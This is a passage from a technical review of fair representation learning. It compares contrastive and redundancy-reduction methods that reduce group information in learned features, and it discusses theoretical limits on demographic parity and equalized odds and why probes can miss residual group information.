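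Wrongly guessed group labels do more damage here than in a method that only reweights the data, because they put the wrong people among the negatives. *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* (2021) proposes keeping a guess only when the classifier is confident and otherwise assigning a group at random. *An Attention-based Framework for Fair Contrastive Learning* combined FSCL with this method and tested it on CelebA with partial group labels. The gap was 25.6 points and accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 39.6 points and 77.7% for SimCLR, which uses no labels.

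Park and colleagues state that their method, FSCL, needs group labels. A variant works without target labels by comparing each anchor with images from its own group and using the other view of the same image as the only positive. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) treats that variant as a special case of its own method.

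## Contrastive and related methods that use group labels but no task labels

The contrastive losses in the previous section need a target label for every training example. A developer who wants one encoder for many tasks may not have those labels yet, or may distrust them. Other methods train the encoder using only group labels, and a small classifier then learns to predict the target label from the frozen features.

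### Comparing people within one group

Contrastive learning without labels rewards an encoder for detecting sex. To prevent this, *Conditional Contrastive Learning* (Tsai, Ma and colleagues, 2021) makes every comparison within one group. For a photograph of a woman, the positive is another view of the same photograph and the negatives are photographs of other women. Since all the photographs show women, sex can't help the encoder pick out the positive. The label-free variant of FSCL follows the same rule.

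In the earlier example with 4,096 faces, half of them women's, an encoder that detected only sex lowered the loss from 9.01 to 8.32. If all 4,096 faces are women's, that encoder gives every pair a similarity of 1, and its loss is 9.01, the same as for an encoder that has learned nothing.

Mutual information gives a more general explanation. Let $V$ and $V'$ be the representations of two views and $A$ the group. Ordinary contrastive training pushes up a lower bound on $I(V;V')$. If $V'$ reveals the group, the chain rule splits this quantity in two:

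$$I(V;V') = I(V;A) + I(V;V'\mid A)$$

$I(V;A)$ is the group information. For two equal groups, it can be at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which equals the reduction in the example. Comparisons within one group raise a bound on only $I(V;V'\mid A)$.

They also slightly penalize group information. In the earlier two-number vector $(y\cos a,\; s\sin a)$, $y$ stands for hair type and $s$ for sex. When a woman is compared with another woman whose hair is different, at a temperature of 0.5, the loss rises from 0.018 at $a = 0°$ to 0.127 at 45° and 0.693 at 90°. The vector has a fixed length, so a larger component for sex leaves a smaller one for features that tell women apart.

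Tsai and colleagues tested the rule on 100 hours of English speech from 251 speakers, treating each speaker as a group. They trained linear classifiers on the frozen features to recognise phonemes and speakers. Phoneme accuracy was 64.3%, up from 63.6% with ordinary contrastive learning, while speaker accuracy fell from 93.4% to 71.2%. Random guessing would identify the speaker about 0.4% of the time, so the features still held a lot of information about the speaker.

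Their fairness tests used the Adult data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and the German credit data, with age. On Adult, the demographic parity gap was 23 points with unrestricted comparisons and 6 points with comparisons within one sex. The AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random high earner above a random low earner, also rose from 0.62 to 0.69. On the credit data, the gap fell from 4 points to 2 and the AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.62.

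These tests don't isolate the effect of the comparisons, because every method, including the unrestricted one, also had an explicit limit on the mutual information between representation and group. An older method with the same limit but no contrastive loss did almost as well on Adult, with a gap of 7 points and an AUC of 0.68. Classifiers trained on the original Adult records usually reach an AUC of about 0.9, so all these representations had lost much of the information that predicts income.

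### Attributes with many values

Comparing people within one group requires enough people from that group in each batch. If the attribute is exact age, a batch may contain only one 80-year-old. *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (Tsai, Li et al., 2022) uses everyone in the batch as a negative and gives more weight to people whose attribute is close to the anchor's. If the anchor is 80, 78-year-olds count for much more than 30-year-olds.

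Let $K$ be a table of the similarities between the attribute values of every two people in a batch of size $b$, and let $c$ be a small constant. For anchor $i$, the method replaces the usual sum over negatives with

$$(b-1)\sum_{j} W_{ji}\,\exp(z_i\cdot z'_j/\tau), \qquad W = (K + cI)^{-1}K$$

where $z'_j$ is the other view of person $j$. If the similarity is 1 for identical values and 0 otherwise, each of the $n$ people who share the anchor's value gets a weight of $1/(n+c)$ and everyone else gets zero. This is the within-group rule again, apart from the anchor's own second view, which the sum also includes.

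The fairness test used 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, each with a random background colour from a continuous range. A classifier recognised the digits with 84.1% accuracy from ordinary contrastive features and 86.4% from the kernel version. A second model predicted the background colour from the same features. Its mean squared error was 48.8 with the ordinary features and 64.7 with the kernel version, which means the kernel features held less information about colour.

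Sorting the colours into ten clusters and comparing pictures only within a cluster worked about as well, with 85.9% accuracy and an error of 64.9. Using more clusters generally removed more colour information, but accuracy fell with more than ten. The main advantage of the kernel version is therefore that it doesn't require choosing the number of clusters. The colours were random, so the test did not include a correlation between colour and digit, which is the situation that causes most trouble in fairness.

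A developer who uses a kernel decides in advance which attribute values count as similar. *An Attention-based Framework for Fair Contrastive Learning* replaces that fixed rule with an attention mechanism, a part of the network that learns how much weight to give each comparison. It is meant to give little weight to those that would teach the encoder the sensitive attribute.

### Matching every group to one distribution

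Negatives also stop the encoder from giving every example the same vector. Some newer self-supervised methods prevent this without negatives, by penalising the encoder when its vectors depart from a chosen distribution, such as an even spread over a sphere.

*Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* addresses a weakness in this approach. If women's vectors fill the northern half of the sphere and an equal number of men's vectors fill the southern half, the vectors cover the sphere evenly, but a single coordinate reveals each person's sex. The paper's method, UOW, therefore requires each group's vectors to match the target distribution separately.

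A short proof shows that this makes the representation $V$ independent of the group $A$. Let $T(R)$ be the probability that the target distribution gives to a region $R$ of the feature space. If every group matches the target, then $P(V\in R\mid A=a) = T(R)$ for every group $a$. Averaging over the groups gives

$$P(V\in R) = \sum_a P(A=a)\,P(V\in R\mid A=a) = T(R)\sum_a P(A=a) = T(R)$$

Therefore $P(V\in R\mid A=a) = P(V\in R)$ for every region $R$ and every group $a$, so $V$ and $A$ are independent. No probe, however complex, could then predict the group better than a guess based only on the groups' sizes.

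The proof needs an exact match over the whole population, but training can only estimate the match from the members of each group in a batch. The full loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{views}} + \lambda\Big[(1-\alpha)\operatorname*{mean}_a D(V_a,T) + \alpha\,D(V,T)\Big]$$

where $L_{\text{views}}$ is the squared distance between each view's vector and the average for that picture, $V_a$ is the representation within group $a$, and $D$ measures how far a distribution is from the target. The last term applies to everyone together. It is redundant in theory but steadies training when a batch has few members of some group.

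The label-free variant of FSCL is a special case. Its loss for anchor $i$, with the other members of the anchor's group as the negatives $N(i)$, is

$$-\frac{z_i\cdot z_i'}{\tau} + \ln\sum_{n\in N(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_n/\tau)$$

For vectors of length 1, $\|z_i-z_i'\|^2 = 2 - 2\,z_i\cdot z_i'$, so the left-hand term is the squared distance between the two views, up to scale and a constant. The logarithm increases as members of the anchor's own group get closer to it. Its average over anchors estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the group's distribution and the uniform distribution on the unit sphere, again up to scale and constants. Label-free FSCL is therefore UOW with $\alpha = 0$, this divergence as $D$, and $\lambda$ determined by the temperature.

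The same framework shows that minimising the penalty in EnD, a method Tartaglione and colleagues proposed in 2021, doesn't guarantee that vectors are independent of group. EnD penalises the absolute dot product between vectors from the same group. In two dimensions, suppose half the men's vectors point to 0° and half to 90°, while half the women's point to 45° and half to 135°. The average absolute dot product is one half in both groups, which is the lowest possible value, but the angle is still enough to tell men from women perfectly.

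### How well the matching works

The UOW researchers trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 for 30 passes through CelebA or Waterbirds, then froze the encoder and fitted a logistic regression to the target labels. The sensitive attribute was sex on CelebA and the background on Waterbirds. The table shows the equalized odds gap and the accuracy, averaged over at least three runs. "Matching overall" applies the target distribution to everyone together. Only ordinary training and FSCL+ used target labels to train the encoder.

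| Method | Attractive: gap | Attractive: accuracy | Big nose: gap | Big nose: accuracy | Waterbirds: gap | Waterbirds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21.4 | 82.4 | 24.6 | 84.4 | 33.8 | 83.8 |
| FSCL+ | 16.6 | 82.5 | 12.4 | 83.6 | 34.3 | 79.4 |
| Matching overall | 31.4 | 80.1 | 27.0 | 82.2 | 52.6 | 73.4 |
| Label-free FSCL | 20.4 | 80.4 | 19.1 | 82.3 | 47.2 | 74.2 |
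| Label-free EnD | 6.0 | 63.8 | 0.1 | 78.8 | 26.2 | 71.1 |
| UOW | 6.5 | 75.7 | 3.6 | 81.5 | 8.1 | 78.3 |

For attractiveness, matching each group separately cut the gap from 31.4 to 6.5 points, but accuracy fell from 80.1% to 75.7%. Label-free FSCL had a much larger gap than UOW, so the choice of $D$ and the strength of the penalty matter a great deal even among methods that share the same principle.

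The gap of 6.5 points is one result on a trade-off curve between accuracy and the gap. The researchers tried 25 combinations of $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ on this task. With a weak penalty, accuracy stayed at 79% to 80%, but the gap was above 24 points. The smallest gap was 1.9 points, with an accuracy of 73.4%.

Results on the other two tasks need more careful interpretation. About a fifth of CelebA's test faces have the "big nose" label, so a classifier that always answers "no" would be right about 79% of the time and show no gap between groups. EnD's result on that task looks like it came from such a classifier. UOW's 81.5% accuracy is only 2 or 3 points above that baseline, while ordinary training is 5 or 6 points above it.

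On Waterbirds, UOW reduced the gap from 52.6 points to 8.1 and raised accuracy from 73.4% to 78.3%. However, landbirds make up about 78% of the usual test pictures, so a classifier that always answered "landbird" would be about as accurate. Overall accuracy can't rule out that UOW's classifier does this, so accuracy on waterbirds alone would be more informative.

The paper also measured how much group information remained, using digits on one of two background colours. A nearest-neighbour classifier recovered the colour every time from features trained with overall matching, and 74.0% of the time from UOW features, where guessing gives 50%. Digit accuracy with UOW was almost unchanged at 96.0%. Using a Gaussian target distribution instead of the sphere lowered colour accuracy to 70.2%. The features therefore still clearly depended on the colour, despite the theorem.

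### A weaker result for FSCL+

Park and colleagues originally reported a gap of 6.5 points for attractiveness with FSCL+. In the re-run shown in the table, the gap was 16.6 points, compared with 21.4 for ordinary training. On Waterbirds, the gap with FSCL+ was no smaller than with ordinary training, and accuracy was 4.4 points lower.

Park and colleagues trained the encoder for 100 passes and then trained a small classifier on it, whereas the re-run started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, trained it for 30 passes and fitted a logistic regression. The re-run used the same encoder, batch size and schedule for all the representation-learning methods. With ordinary training, the re-run had a gap of 21.4 points instead of 27.8 and an accuracy of 82.4% instead of 79.6%.

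A shared setup makes the comparison even-handed, but it may not suit FSCL+, whose results could depend on longer training. We can't determine from the re-run which difference mattered, but it shows that the original gap doesn't necessarily hold in another reasonable setup.

### When the gap grows back

In another experiment, the UOW researchers trained the CelebA encoder from random weights, without the term for everyone together. After 49 passes, a linear classifier for attractiveness was 72.0% accurate, with a gap of 3.2 points. After 75 passes, the gap was 7.3 points. After 200 passes, accuracy had risen to 75.8%, but the gap was 31.7 points, about as large as with overall matching.

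They suggest that the projection head may be responsible, because the encoder's output $h$ can retain group information that is missing from the head's output $z$, as it retained information about image rotation in the SimCLR test.

The practical remedy is to stop training early, while the gap on validation data is still small. Measuring that gap requires people with both a group label and a target label, so the method now needs some target labels, though far fewer of them.

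Small groups cause a different problem. The researchers made artificial pictures of engraved metal parts, each with a prominent code and a faint texture that identifies the part. The code defined the group, and the model had to match pictures of the same part among parts with the same code. When each code appeared with only two textures in training, UOW raised the retrieval score (mean average precision) from 78.2% to 90.9%. With 128 textures per code, both methods scored almost 99%.

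In the two-texture case, the loss without the overall term failed almost completely, scoring 7.5% at the $\lambda$ that otherwise worked best. Having a single texture per code is the label-free counterpart of a perfect correlation between group and label. The version of UOW used here can't be computed in that case, because there is nothing to compare within a group.

### Several attributes at once

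A representation can be independent of sex and independent of age but still depend on their combination. Suppose there are equal numbers of young women, older women, young men and older men, and a feature is 1 for young women and older men and 0 for everyone else. The feature is 1 for half of the women and half of the men, and for half of the younger and half of the older people, but it still separates young women from older women.

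UOW avoids this by treating each combination of sex and age as a group and matching all four groups to the target. The researchers tested this joint version on predicting attractiveness in CelebA. They compared it with a version that matched only the two sexes and one that added separate, equally weighted penalties for sex and age.

| Matching | Accuracy | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap over four groups |
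|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 80.1 | 31.2 | 20.1 | 29.0 |
| By sex only | 75.9 | 6.4 | 17.9 | 13.0 |
| By sex and by age, separately | 77.7 | 26.1 | 15.7 | 22.9 |
| By combination | 75.2 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 12.8 |

Matching by combination did much better than the separate penalties, though the researchers acknowledge that tuning the two weights might have helped the penalties. The gap over four groups was about the same as with matching by sex alone (12.8 points against 13.0, well within the variation between runs), but the gap by age was smaller and the gap by sex was larger.

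The measure over four groups is smaller than the gap by sex in three of the four rows, so it is probably an average over pairs of groups and not the largest difference. It could therefore hide a large gap for one combination. As with FSCL, adding more attributes would leave too few people from rare combinations in a batch to estimate their distribution well.

### When few people have a group label

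All of these methods assume that the developer knows everyone's group. *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* reports that when only part of the data had group labels, existing fairness methods did worse than ordinary training on all the target labels.

Qi, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Optimization for Adversarial Fair Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, leave the contrastive loss alone and use the group labels only in an adversarial term, which trains the encoder $E$ against a group predictor $G$:

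$$\min_{E}\max_{G}\; L_{\text{contrast}}(E) + \beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ln G_a(E(x))\big]$$

Here $G_a$ is the probability that $G$ gives to the person's true group $a$. The contrastive loss uses all the data, while the average on the right covers only people with a group label.

For a given encoder, the best possible $G$ makes that average equal to $I(V;A) - H(A)$, where $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the group before seeing the features. The encoder can't change $H(A)$, so it can lower this term only by reducing the group information $I(V;A)$. Minimizing this term alone would give every group the same distribution of representations. But the contrastive loss still rewards group information, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

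Adversarial training is often unstable. Qi and colleagues designed an algorithm, SoFCLR, and proved that under certain conditions it converges to a point where the gradient is close to zero, though this need not be the best solution. One condition is that the group predictor's objective is sufficiently well-behaved.

They then compared methods on CelebA with sex labels for 5% of the training pictures. The table gives the results for attractiveness. "SimCLR with within-group comparisons" added a conditional contrastive loss on the labelled 5%. Ordinary training used only those pictures, with their target labels.

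| Method | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.2 | 25.6 | 45.4 |
| SimCLR | 80.1 | 26.6 | 45.0 |
| SimCLR with within-group comparisons | 79.9 | 22.2 | 39.6 |
| SoFCLR | 80.0 | 14.9 | 36.5 |

SoFCLR had the smallest gaps at almost the same accuracy. Qi and colleagues tuned every method to stay within 1% of ordinary training's accuracy, which makes the gaps easier to compare. But they tuned on validation data with both group and target labels, so target labels again influenced the choice of encoder.

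They also tested whether the benefit transfers by training encoders on CelebA and then fitting a linear classifier on UTKFace to predict sex, with age as the sensitive attribute. The equalized odds gap was 6.9 points with SimCLR, 5.8 when within-group comparisons were added and 4.5 with SoFCLR, while accuracy was between 89% and 90% for all three. The improvement is small in absolute terms, but most papers offer a less direct test of whether a representation can be reused.

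Zhang, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware Contrastive Learning with Partially Annotated Sensitive Attributes*, use the 5% of photographs labelled for sex to train an image editor that changes a person's apparent sex. Their method, FairCL, produces a male and a female version of every photograph. It treats the two versions as a positive pair and uses same-sex versions of other photographs as negatives. Comparing only within groups means that detecting sex no longer lowers the contrastive loss. In FairCL, detecting sex also raises the loss, because it pushes the two versions of a photograph apart.

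The labelled 5% of pictures is not enough for the editor, so a classifier predicts the sex of the person in each remaining picture, and the program keeps only the confident predictions. The edited pictures then provide more training data for the classifier, and the two steps repeat. Wrong predictions can make the edited pictures worse, but they never directly determine which pictures the encoder compares.

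Across eight combinations of target label and sensitive attribute on CelebA, the average equalized odds gap was 23.4 points with SimCLR and 11.1 with FairCL. Average accuracy was 78.6% with SimCLR and 77.4% with FairCL. FSCL, which used target labels as well as guessed group labels, had an average gap of 12.0 points and an average accuracy of 77.0%.

The editor also reproduces differences in habits between men and women. More than 80% of the women in CelebA wear lipstick but fewer than 1% of the men do, so the editor sometimes adds lipstick when it changes a male face to a female one. The encoder then learns to ignore lipstick and can't support a later task that depends on it. Zhang and colleagues add that the method depends on the quality of the edited images, which could be lower for subjects that are harder to edit than faces.

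Results from different papers are hard to compare. For attractiveness and sex, SimCLR's gap was 26.6 points in Qi and colleagues' experiments, 29.4 in Park and colleagues' and 36.2 in Zhang and colleagues'. The CelebA figures quoted earlier from the attention paper, for SimCLR and for FSCL with guessed labels, are identical to Zhang and colleagues' figures for sex and age combined. They probably come from one set of runs and shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence.

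### Contrastive and redundancy-reduction training on medical data

Cheong and colleagues compared contrastive training with redundancy reduction, which uses no negatives. Redundancy-reduction methods pull two views of the same example together and keep the features different from one another. VICReg, the standard version, keeps each feature's variance above a minimum and the correlations between features low.

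FairSSL adapts VICReg to datasets with two kinds of data per person, such as video and sound. It cuts each recording into segments, averages the segments of one kind, and pulls that average towards each segment of the other kind. In variant M1, both kinds come from the same person, while in M2 they can come from any two people in the batch. Both variants use each person's identity but no group or target labels. Two further variants also use target labels.

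They tested sex differences on four datasets. D-Vlog has 961 video blogs by people with and without depression, and MODMA has brain and speech recordings of 53 people, 24 of them with depression. MIMIC-CXR has 377,110 chest X-rays with reports, and MIMIC-III has intensive care records, which the model uses to predict death in hospital. Their summary score combines four ratios between the sexes, and a score of 1 is best.

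| Dataset | Contrastive methods | Redundancy reduction | FairSSL, M1 | FairSSL, M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vlog | 0.10 to 0.52 | 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| MODMA | 0.09 to 0.58 | 0.25 to 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.41 to 0.94 | 0.67 to 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Neither family was consistently fairer. Contrastive methods did better on D-Vlog, the ranges overlapped on MODMA and MIMIC-III, and all the methods scored close to 1 on the large X-ray dataset. FairSSL's advantage was largest on the two small datasets, where a few predictions can change a ratio considerably.

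The D-Vlog scores also have problems, because the formula can give a higher score to ratios that are further from 1. The score is the absolute value of 1 minus the ratios' average distance from 1. CoMM, a contrastive method, had ratios of 1.30, 2.88, 4.49 and 0.77, which are 1.475 from 1 on average. One minus 1.475 is −0.475, so its score was 0.47. QUEST, another contrastive method, scored only 0.17, although its ratios were closer to 1 on average.

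The equal opportunity ratio is about 2.2 times the demographic parity ratio in 15 of the 18 rows of the D-Vlog results, which would be very unlikely if the rates had been measured separately. M2 is one of the exceptions, so part of its lead may come from how the researchers calculated that ratio.

Another possible explanation for M1's result on D-Vlog is that it labelled everyone depressed. Its accuracy was 0.58 and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.73. About 58% of the video blogs are by people with depression, so a classifier that labelled everyone depressed would get the same two numbers. Its demographic parity and equalized odds ratios would both be exactly 1, as M1's were.

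## Why features with less group information may not give equal outcomes

Many of the methods described so far try to make outcomes more equal by reducing the group information in the features. A short proof supports this approach for demographic parity, but it covers less than many papers assume.

### What independence guarantees

Let $Z$ be the representation, $A$ the group and $h$ any yes-or-no classifier built on $Z$. If $Z$ is independent of $A$, its distribution is the same in both groups, and therefore

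$$P(h(Z)=1\mid A=0) = P(h(Z)=1\mid A=1)$$

for every $h$. Nobody who sees only $Z$ can create a demographic parity gap on that population, even on purpose.

Real features are never exactly independent of the group, but an approximate version also holds. Any classifier can double as a guess about the group, with "yes" meaning group 1 and "no" meaning group 0. The balanced accuracy of that guess, its average accuracy over the two groups, is

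$$b = \tfrac12\Big[P(h(Z)=0\mid A=0) + P(h(Z)=1\mid A=1)\Big] = \tfrac12\,(1+\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is group 1's acceptance rate minus group 0's. So the gap equals $2b-1$, and no classifier can have a larger gap than the best possible group predictor allows. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, build a method on this inequality. If the best predictor has a balanced accuracy of 60%, every classifier's gap is at most 20 points.

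If a probe can predict the group from the features better than chance, the features allow unequal outcomes. In the UOW experiment with digits, a nearest-neighbour classifier identified the background colour 74% of the time. With two equally common colours, that classifier has a demographic parity gap of 48 percentage points. But a probe that fails doesn't rule out a gap, because a better probe might succeed.

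### The cost when base rates differ

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that demographic parity forces errors when the groups' base rates differ. Let $p_a$ be the base rate of group $a$, $r_a$ the share of the group that the classifier labels positive, and $e_a$ its error rate. If 60% of a group are positive and the classifier labels only 40% positive, it must be wrong about at least 20%. In general, $e_a \ge |r_a - p_a|$. Demographic parity makes both shares equal to some $r$, so

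$$e_0 + e_1 \;\ge\; |r-p_0| + |r-p_1| \;\ge\; |p_0-p_1|$$

by the triangle inequality. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 40 points, and at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more. The developer's choice of $r$ decides who bears the errors.

| Share accepted in both groups | Lowest possible error, base rate 0.6 | Lowest possible error, base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
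| 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 40% | 0% |

Suppose the group with the lower base rate makes up a tenth of the population. Accepting 60% of everyone then gives an overall error of only 4%, but all of that error is in the smaller group. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy would prefer that option.

If a gap of $\Delta_{DP}$ remains, the sum of the two groups' error rates is at least $|p_0-p_1| - \Delta_{DP}$. This bound applies to any classifier, but it counts any disagreement with the recorded labels as an error, so if those labels are biased, some of the counted errors are corrections.

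Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on the Adult data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have a high income. A moderate adversarial penalty cut the demographic parity gap from 18.9 points to 3.2, but raised the sum of the error rates for men and women from 27.5 points to 29.5. Both sums are well above the theoretical minimum. A penalty ten times as strong cut the gap only slightly more, to 2.8 points, but raised the sum to 36.0.

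Their figures also imply that, under the moderate penalty, the error rose from about 19.5% to 20.1% for men and from about 8.0% to 9.5% for women. The gap narrowed from 11.5 points to 10.6 only because the error rose more for women, who started with the lower error, so this is a small case of levelling down.

They also prove, however, that independent features bring the groups' error rates close together if the labels contain little noise and the same rule links inputs to labels in both groups. They attribute the small improvement on Adult to those conditions not holding.

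### Equalized odds needs a different condition

A representation that is independent of the group does not guarantee equalized odds. The invented example below has 100 people in each group and a representation with one binary feature.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 60 | 20 |
| Of these, feature is 1 | 40 | 20 |
| Not qualified | 40 | 80 |
| Of these, feature is 1 | 0 | 20 |

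The feature is 1 for 40 people in each group, so it is independent of the group and no probe can use it to predict the group better than guessing. A classifier that accepts everyone with a 1 accepts 67% of the qualified people and none of the unqualified people in group 0, but 100% of the qualified people and 25% of the unqualified people in group 1.

When two groups have different base rates, no choice of features lets a useful classifier satisfy equalized odds and also accept both groups at the same rate. Under equalized odds, the true positive rate $T$ and false positive rate $F$ are the same in both groups, so group $a$'s acceptance rate is $F + p_a(T-F)$, where $p_a$ is its base rate. Since the base rates differ, the acceptance rates are equal only if $T = F$, which means that the classifier accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often.

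Every classifier on $Z$ satisfies equalized odds if $Z$ is independent of group given the label. This means $Z$ has the same distribution in both groups among qualified people, and also among unqualified people, so the two groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

Such features can still reveal a lot about the group. In the example, a feature that equals "qualified" meets the condition perfectly. A probe that predicts group 0 for qualified people and group 1 for the rest is correct for 60% of group 0 and 80% of group 1, a balanced accuracy of 70%. A developer who cares about equalized odds therefore has to run the probe separately among people with each label. The difference between group information overall and within each label also explains how FSCL+ could nearly close the equal opportunity gap on CelebA and still leave a large demographic parity gap.

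### Reusing an encoder on other people and other tasks

The guarantee for features that are independent of group also holds only in the population where they are independent. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no fixed representation can guarantee demographic parity on every population unless it gives everyone the same value.

They argue that if the representation takes at least two values, a user can build a classifier that accepts some people and rejects others. This classifier must accept some kind of person in one group and reject some kind of person in the other. In a population made up half of each kind, the two groups' acceptance rates differ by 100 percentage points.

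That population is extreme, but ordinary changes in a population can also create a gap. Suppose a representation's only feature is 1 for 60% of loan applicants with a degree and 20% of those without, whatever their sex. If half the women and half the men have degrees, the feature is 1 for 40% of each sex. At another branch, 90% of the female applicants and half the male applicants have degrees. The feature is now 1 for 56% of the women and 40% of the men, so a classifier that accepts applicants whose feature is 1 has an acceptance rate 16 percentage points higher for women, though neither the encoder nor the classifier has changed.

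Lechner and colleagues give similar examples, such as university programs whose applicants change from year to year and a bank branch where the ratio between the groups differs from the training data. A change in the groups' sizes alone would not change the demographic parity gap, because demographic parity compares rates within each group. The gap changes only when different kinds of people apply from within a group.

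The guarantee weakens as the change in population grows. If no event's probability within a group changes by more than $\delta$, each group's acceptance rate moves by at most $\delta$ and the gap between groups grows by at most $2\delta$. To check this, a developer needs a sample with group labels from the new population. A reused encoder can still help without a guarantee, as SoFCLR did when Qi and colleagues moved it from CelebA to UTKFace.

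Equalized odds is harder to guarantee because it depends on the task as well as the population. Lechner and colleagues consider two tasks on the same people, at least one of which has different base rates in the two groups. They prove that no representation can allow perfect predictions for both tasks and also guarantee equalized odds for both, whatever classifier the user builds. (The proof overlooks a trivial exception, in which one task's labels are the exact opposite of the other's.)

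For example, suppose 60% of women and 20% of men have wavy hair, and half of each sex wears glasses, regardless of hair type. If the features reveal hair type perfectly, a user can apply the wavy-hair classifier to the glasses task. It then correctly predicts glasses for 60% of the women who wear them but only 20% of the men who do.

Lechner and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who may build any classifier, from one who cares only about accuracy. If the features predict both labels perfectly, the accuracy-driven user would build two perfect classifiers with no equalized odds gap. The theorem therefore limits what a developer can promise about a malicious user, but has little bearing on an accuracy-driven one.

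### When removing group information can help accuracy

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) consider developers who want better predictions for every group, not just smaller gaps between groups. They divide an input into features caused by the condition of interest, such as a skin lesion, and features caused by the group, such as skin pigmentation. They call a dataset biased if the group features help predict the label even when the condition features are known.

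In their terms, a fair representation is effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have encoded, and harmless if it keeps everything that helps to predict the label in the test data. An ideal model ignores features that don't help, so a fair representation can be effective only if the training data are biased, and harmless only if the test data are unbiased. It therefore can't be both effective and harmless when the training and test data come from the same distribution.

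The argument assumes that ordinary training encodes only useful features. This is reasonable for an ideal model with unlimited data but less so for a real network. Jones and colleagues therefore also trained 660 models to recognise diseases in X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images, using five datasets and 11 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. When the training and test data had the same distribution, adversarial training left accuracy unchanged or lowered it for both groups in all 11 combinations.

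They then damaged one group's training data in three ways and tested on undamaged data. They dropped examples to change the base rate, altered images so that the disease looked different, or corrupted labels. Adversarial training beat ordinary training only when they altered the images and a network could easily recognise the group from the image. In that case, it improved accuracy for the group whose images were altered. When the group was hard to recognise, adversarial training substantially reduced accuracy for both groups, probably because the features that reveal the group were entangled with those that reveal the disease.

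This distinction helps in interpreting results on other datasets. The usual CelebA test pictures resemble the training ones, so by this argument a method that removes group information should lose some accuracy. Waterbirds and the balanced UTKFace tests remove the correlation at test time, so such methods may improve accuracy there. Jones and colleagues did not test mixup or contrastive losses.

### What a probe can miss

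Most evidence that an encoder has removed group information comes from a probe that fails to find it. This evidence can be misleading, as an example from Lechner and colleagues shows. Two features are each 1 for half of each group, so neither alone predicts group. But the two features are always equal in one group and always different in the other. Logistic regression, a standard linear probe, gives both features a weight of zero and can only guess. A small neural network can learn to check whether the features match, and so identifies everyone's group correctly.

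*Provably Fair Representations* (2017) criticised earlier work for relying on the failure of one particular learner. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* similarly warns that users may have more powerful models than those the developer used to hide the group.

Even the same probe can give different results depending on how the features are scaled. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) reports that a classifier could not predict the group from adversarially trained features, but the same classifier could after standard scaling, which gives every feature a mean of zero and the same spread. The adversarial training had apparently hidden the group information from the adversary without removing it. This can happen, for example, when a feature differs between groups by an amount too small for an ordinary training run to pick up.

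Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, argue that some networks can't remove group information. If every layer is deterministic and maps different inputs to different outputs, each representation corresponds to exactly one input, so a powerful enough probe could recover whatever the input revealed about the group. In symbols, $I(Z;A) = I(X;A)$, where $X$ is the input, $Z$ is the representation and $A$ is the group.

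The theorem has more exceptions than its wording suggests. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs can merge some inputs by giving them the same output, although for a finite dataset almost any choice of weights gives different people different outputs. The activation function ReLU also merges inputs, and ResNet-18, the network in many of the CelebA experiments, uses it. Noise and coarse rounding create exceptions too. Even when the information is present, it may be too hard for any realistic user to extract.

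Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods, none based on mixup or contrastive learning, on six datasets. They used software that automatically searches many kinds of models and settings, rather than a few hand-picked probes, and ran 110,000 searches in total. They conclude that methods without randomness or rounding have serious problems removing group information, even though their features can look fair at first.

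### Probe accuracy and measured gaps

Even if probes were reliable, we would still need to know whether lower probe accuracy goes with smaller gaps. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) tested this with eight training methods on two text tasks from their earlier work, classifying tweet sentiment and classifying 28 professions. The sensitive attributes were again the writer's dialect and the person's sex.

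Null-space projection and adversarial training try to remove group information. FairBatch and EO-GLB change how much each example counts in training, to shrink the gap between groups directly. A gated model instead feeds each person's group into the classifier. Of the two contrastive methods, the same team's earlier one mixes the groups together overall, and the other mixes them separately within each label.

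They trained every method five times and used a neural network as the probe. The gap is the same root-mean-square measure as in their earlier paper.

| Method | Tweets: gap | Tweets: probe | Professions: gap | Professions: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.8 | 87.9 | 14.9 | 98.0 |
| Null-space projection | 14.4 | 86.7 | 11.4 | 97.6 |
| Adversarial training | 9.6 | 78.8 | 9.4 | 88.6 |
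| FairBatch | 9.4 | 88.4 | 10.5 | 98.0 |
| EO-GLB | 9.9 | 85.7 | 11.6 | 97.2 |
| Gated model | 9.9 | 100.0 | 9.6 | 100.0 |
| Contrastive, overall | 11.9 | 54.2 | 15.7 | 76.3 |
| Contrastive, within labels | 15.9 | 80.1 | 14.8 | 84.9 |

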